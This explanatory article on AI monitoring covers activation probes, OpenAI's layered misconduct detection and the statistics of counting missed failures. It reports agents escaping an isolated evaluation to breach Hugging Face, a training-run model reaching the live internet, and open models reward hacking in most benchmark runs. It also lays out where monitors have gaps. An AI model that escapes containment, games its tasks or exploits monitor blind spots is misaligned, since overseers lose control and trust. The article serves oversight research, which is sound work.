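When monitors read text as the model generated it, 2.8% of their verdicts changed, mostly because the text had changed. Rounding can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too. In one common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size caused a quarter of the responses to diverge by the twentieth token. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the tokens differed, but in only 0.12% to 0.15% of those where they matched.

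Accuracy alone would hide most of these changes, because verdicts went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the probes still ranked cases about as well overall. The one complete failure was Gemma-3-4B, whose activations were too large for another 16-bit format, leaving no usable numbers at three of the four layers tested. Apart from such breakdowns, rounding seems a minor problem for a monitor that reads prompts. But an engineer who reruns an agent from its prompt to check an old alarm may get different behaviour and therefore a different verdict.

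### Probes for a model's own misconduct

Google's probes screen for harmful user requests. The Anthropic probes described in the same January overview also target misuse, in this case related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Detecting misconduct by the model itself is a different task, because the user's request may be harmless.

In *reward hacking*, a model earns credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) did this in 50% to 96% of runs on three benchmarks for agents.

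The researchers found a direction in activation space by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To learn what it represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described computer manufacturers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image program that had cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire says its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well beyond their training data.

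The text examples are good evidence that the direction is connected with gaming a measure, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" when they are doing it. The direction might become active because a task offers an opportunity to cheat, whether or not the model takes it. Comparing runs of the same task with and without cheating would separate these explanations. Accuracy would also be a poor measure of these probes where 96% of runs involve cheating, because a monitor that flags every run would be right 96% of the time.

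### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI now uses activation probes as part of a larger system for detecting misconduct by its models. It expanded the system after agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running on those evaluations. In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

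OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four layers. The table follows Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the publication.

| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's activations | Screen cheaply, accepting false alarms in order to miss less |
| Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for signs of misconduct, with the context the agent had when it acted |
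| Investigating agents | The agent's full history | Reconstruct the case and can run code in an isolated environment |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, network logs and other system records | Decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. The reviewer can therefore find a failure in this sample even if the activations contain no trace of it that the probes can detect. According to Diario TI, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misconduct.

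The last layer also uses outside evidence. If an agent runs a command that contacts an external server, the network log can record the connection even when the agent has no information about it.

Some of the most sensitive traffic bypasses the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts, go straight to the model-based reviewer, as does internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. The system therefore doesn't show that probes alone are good enough for the work OpenAI worries about most.

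By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models across most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This coverage makes it possible to detect failures in more places, but it does not show how often the monitors detect them.

### A replay and a live alert

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying recorded activity from the July incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. The replay suggests that the agents' recorded activity contained enough evidence for an early warning, and that the main problem in July was the lack of a monitor.

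But OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the system. Engineers who had studied those transcripts would know what to look for, even without training a monitor on them. The replay also tests a single case, chosen because people had already discovered it, whereas the failures of most concern are those nobody has discovered. A monitor that raised an alarm on every session would pass the same test, so judging the early warning requires knowing how many other alarms the security team would have received that day. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared.

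A recording also cannot show what would happen after an alert. In a live incident, responders might misread the alert, or agents might change course once somebody intervened. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, helped to investigate the incident. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on the investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not do so either. If the model was still unavailable in October and nobody had stored its activations, the replay could have tested the monitors that read text but not probes on that model.

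An alert in September is stronger evidence because nobody had selected the case in advance and the alert had to reach a person amid the day's other work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

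If frontier training runs already bypassed the probes in September, the layers that read the model's reasoning and actions made the catch. It would then show that a separate monitor can detect misconduct in time to intervene, but would provide no evidence about activations. Like the replay, the catch is a single success, and it gives no detection rate because the number of similar events that went unnoticed is unknown. Outside researchers who reviewed the system as it stood in July found gaps in its coverage, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

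### Estimating missed failures

A random sample of unflagged traffic makes it possible to estimate how many failures the probes miss. Suppose that one million unflagged sessions contain ten failures, and that reviewers examine a random 5%, or 50,000 sessions. Each failure has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the reviewers see none is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

More often than not, then, the sample will contain no failures even though ten exist. An empty sample still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in 50,000 sessions is $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.00006. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that there are at most about 60 failures per million sessions, six times the true number in the example.

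If reviewers find no failures in $n$ sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, they would have to review about three million sessions without finding a failure.

Each failure found in the sample adds 20 to the estimate for the unflagged traffic. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 110. An estimate of the probes' detection rate is just as uncertain. If the probes flagged 90 real failures and missed ten, their true detection rate is 90%, but a sample with no failures allows for 60 missed failures, which would make the rate as low as 60%.

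Sampling is much more likely to catch a failure that involves many sessions. The July incident involved hundreds of agents. If 200 unflagged sessions each contain visible evidence of the same incident, the chance that a 5% sample misses all of them is about 1 in 28,000. If a single agent misbehaves once, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

These calculations all assume that reviewers recognize every failure they see. If they recognize only half, the upper limit doubles to about 120 per million. If nobody knows what share they recognize, finding no failures in the sample sets no limit. Engineers can measure that share by inserting known failures into the traffic, but reviewers may do worse on the failures that the probes missed, which could be subtler than the inserted ones. The reviewer is also a language model, and having it read more sessions will not expose a mistake that it shares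 with the agent.

False alarms also complicate the estimate. A reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand will raise about 50 false alarms in the sample, which contains an average of 0.5 real failures. Someone has to investigate the flagged sessions before the count is meaningful, and network logs and runnable code help with this.

Sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold could make the search more efficient, if the estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection. This helps find missed failures that still scored fairly high, but not failures that leave no usable trace in the activations, since those can have any score.

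### The cost of checking a rare error

It takes even more data to check whether a model's stated probabilities are right. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a theoretical study from April, proves that the cost of verifying calibration rises steeply as errors become rare. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate, $\delta$ the precision required, and $L$ a limit on how fast the calibration gap can change with the stated confidence. The number of labelled cases needed grows at least as fast as

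$$\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\delta^3}.$$

The auditor divides the cases by confidence into about $L/\delta$ bins, so that the gap changes by no more than about $\delta$ within each bin. When errors are rare, measuring the error rate in one bin to within $\delta$ takes about $\varepsilon/\delta^2$ cases. Multiplying the number of bins by the number of cases per bin gives a rough derivation of the formula.

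A precision of one percentage point is useful for a model that is wrong 20% of the time but too coarse for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time, so $\delta$ has to shrink along with $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the number of labelled cases needed to check calibration grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a precision of one fifth of the error rate, with $L = 1$ and ignoring constant factors, checking calibration takes about 12,500 labelled cases at an error rate of 10% and 1.25 million at 1%. Measuring only the error rate takes about 250 and 2,500 cases, respectively. For MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the study finds that at an error rate of about 16% the smallest calibration error an auditor can verify is about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy.

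Counting the failures a monitor misses is easier than checking whether its risk scores are accurate, because counting resembles measuring an error rate. An operator who also wants to check the scores must find out, for example, whether sessions scored at one in a thousand fail that often.

*The Verification Tax* also proves that an auditor cannot avoid this burden by using a language model's judgment in place of true labels. Suppose a model's confidence is 100% on every answer. It might always be right, with a calibration error of 0, or always wrong, with a calibration error of 1. Without some assumption about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth, the same verdicts are possible in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. This is a worst case, and a competent judge will usually do far better. But the theorem shows that the sampling example needs its assumption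 about reviewers, and that evidence for that assumption has to come from checked cases.

In December, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misconduct and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. The company also uses auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments to provoke misconduct. These audits can uncover failures that would rarely appear in a random sample and test whether the monitors catch them. Because the auditors choose the conditions, the results cannot be used as a failure rate for ordinary use.

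In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These may lead to more independent evidence. Apollo's work will include assessing whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, and Goodfire will analyse model internals during training runs.
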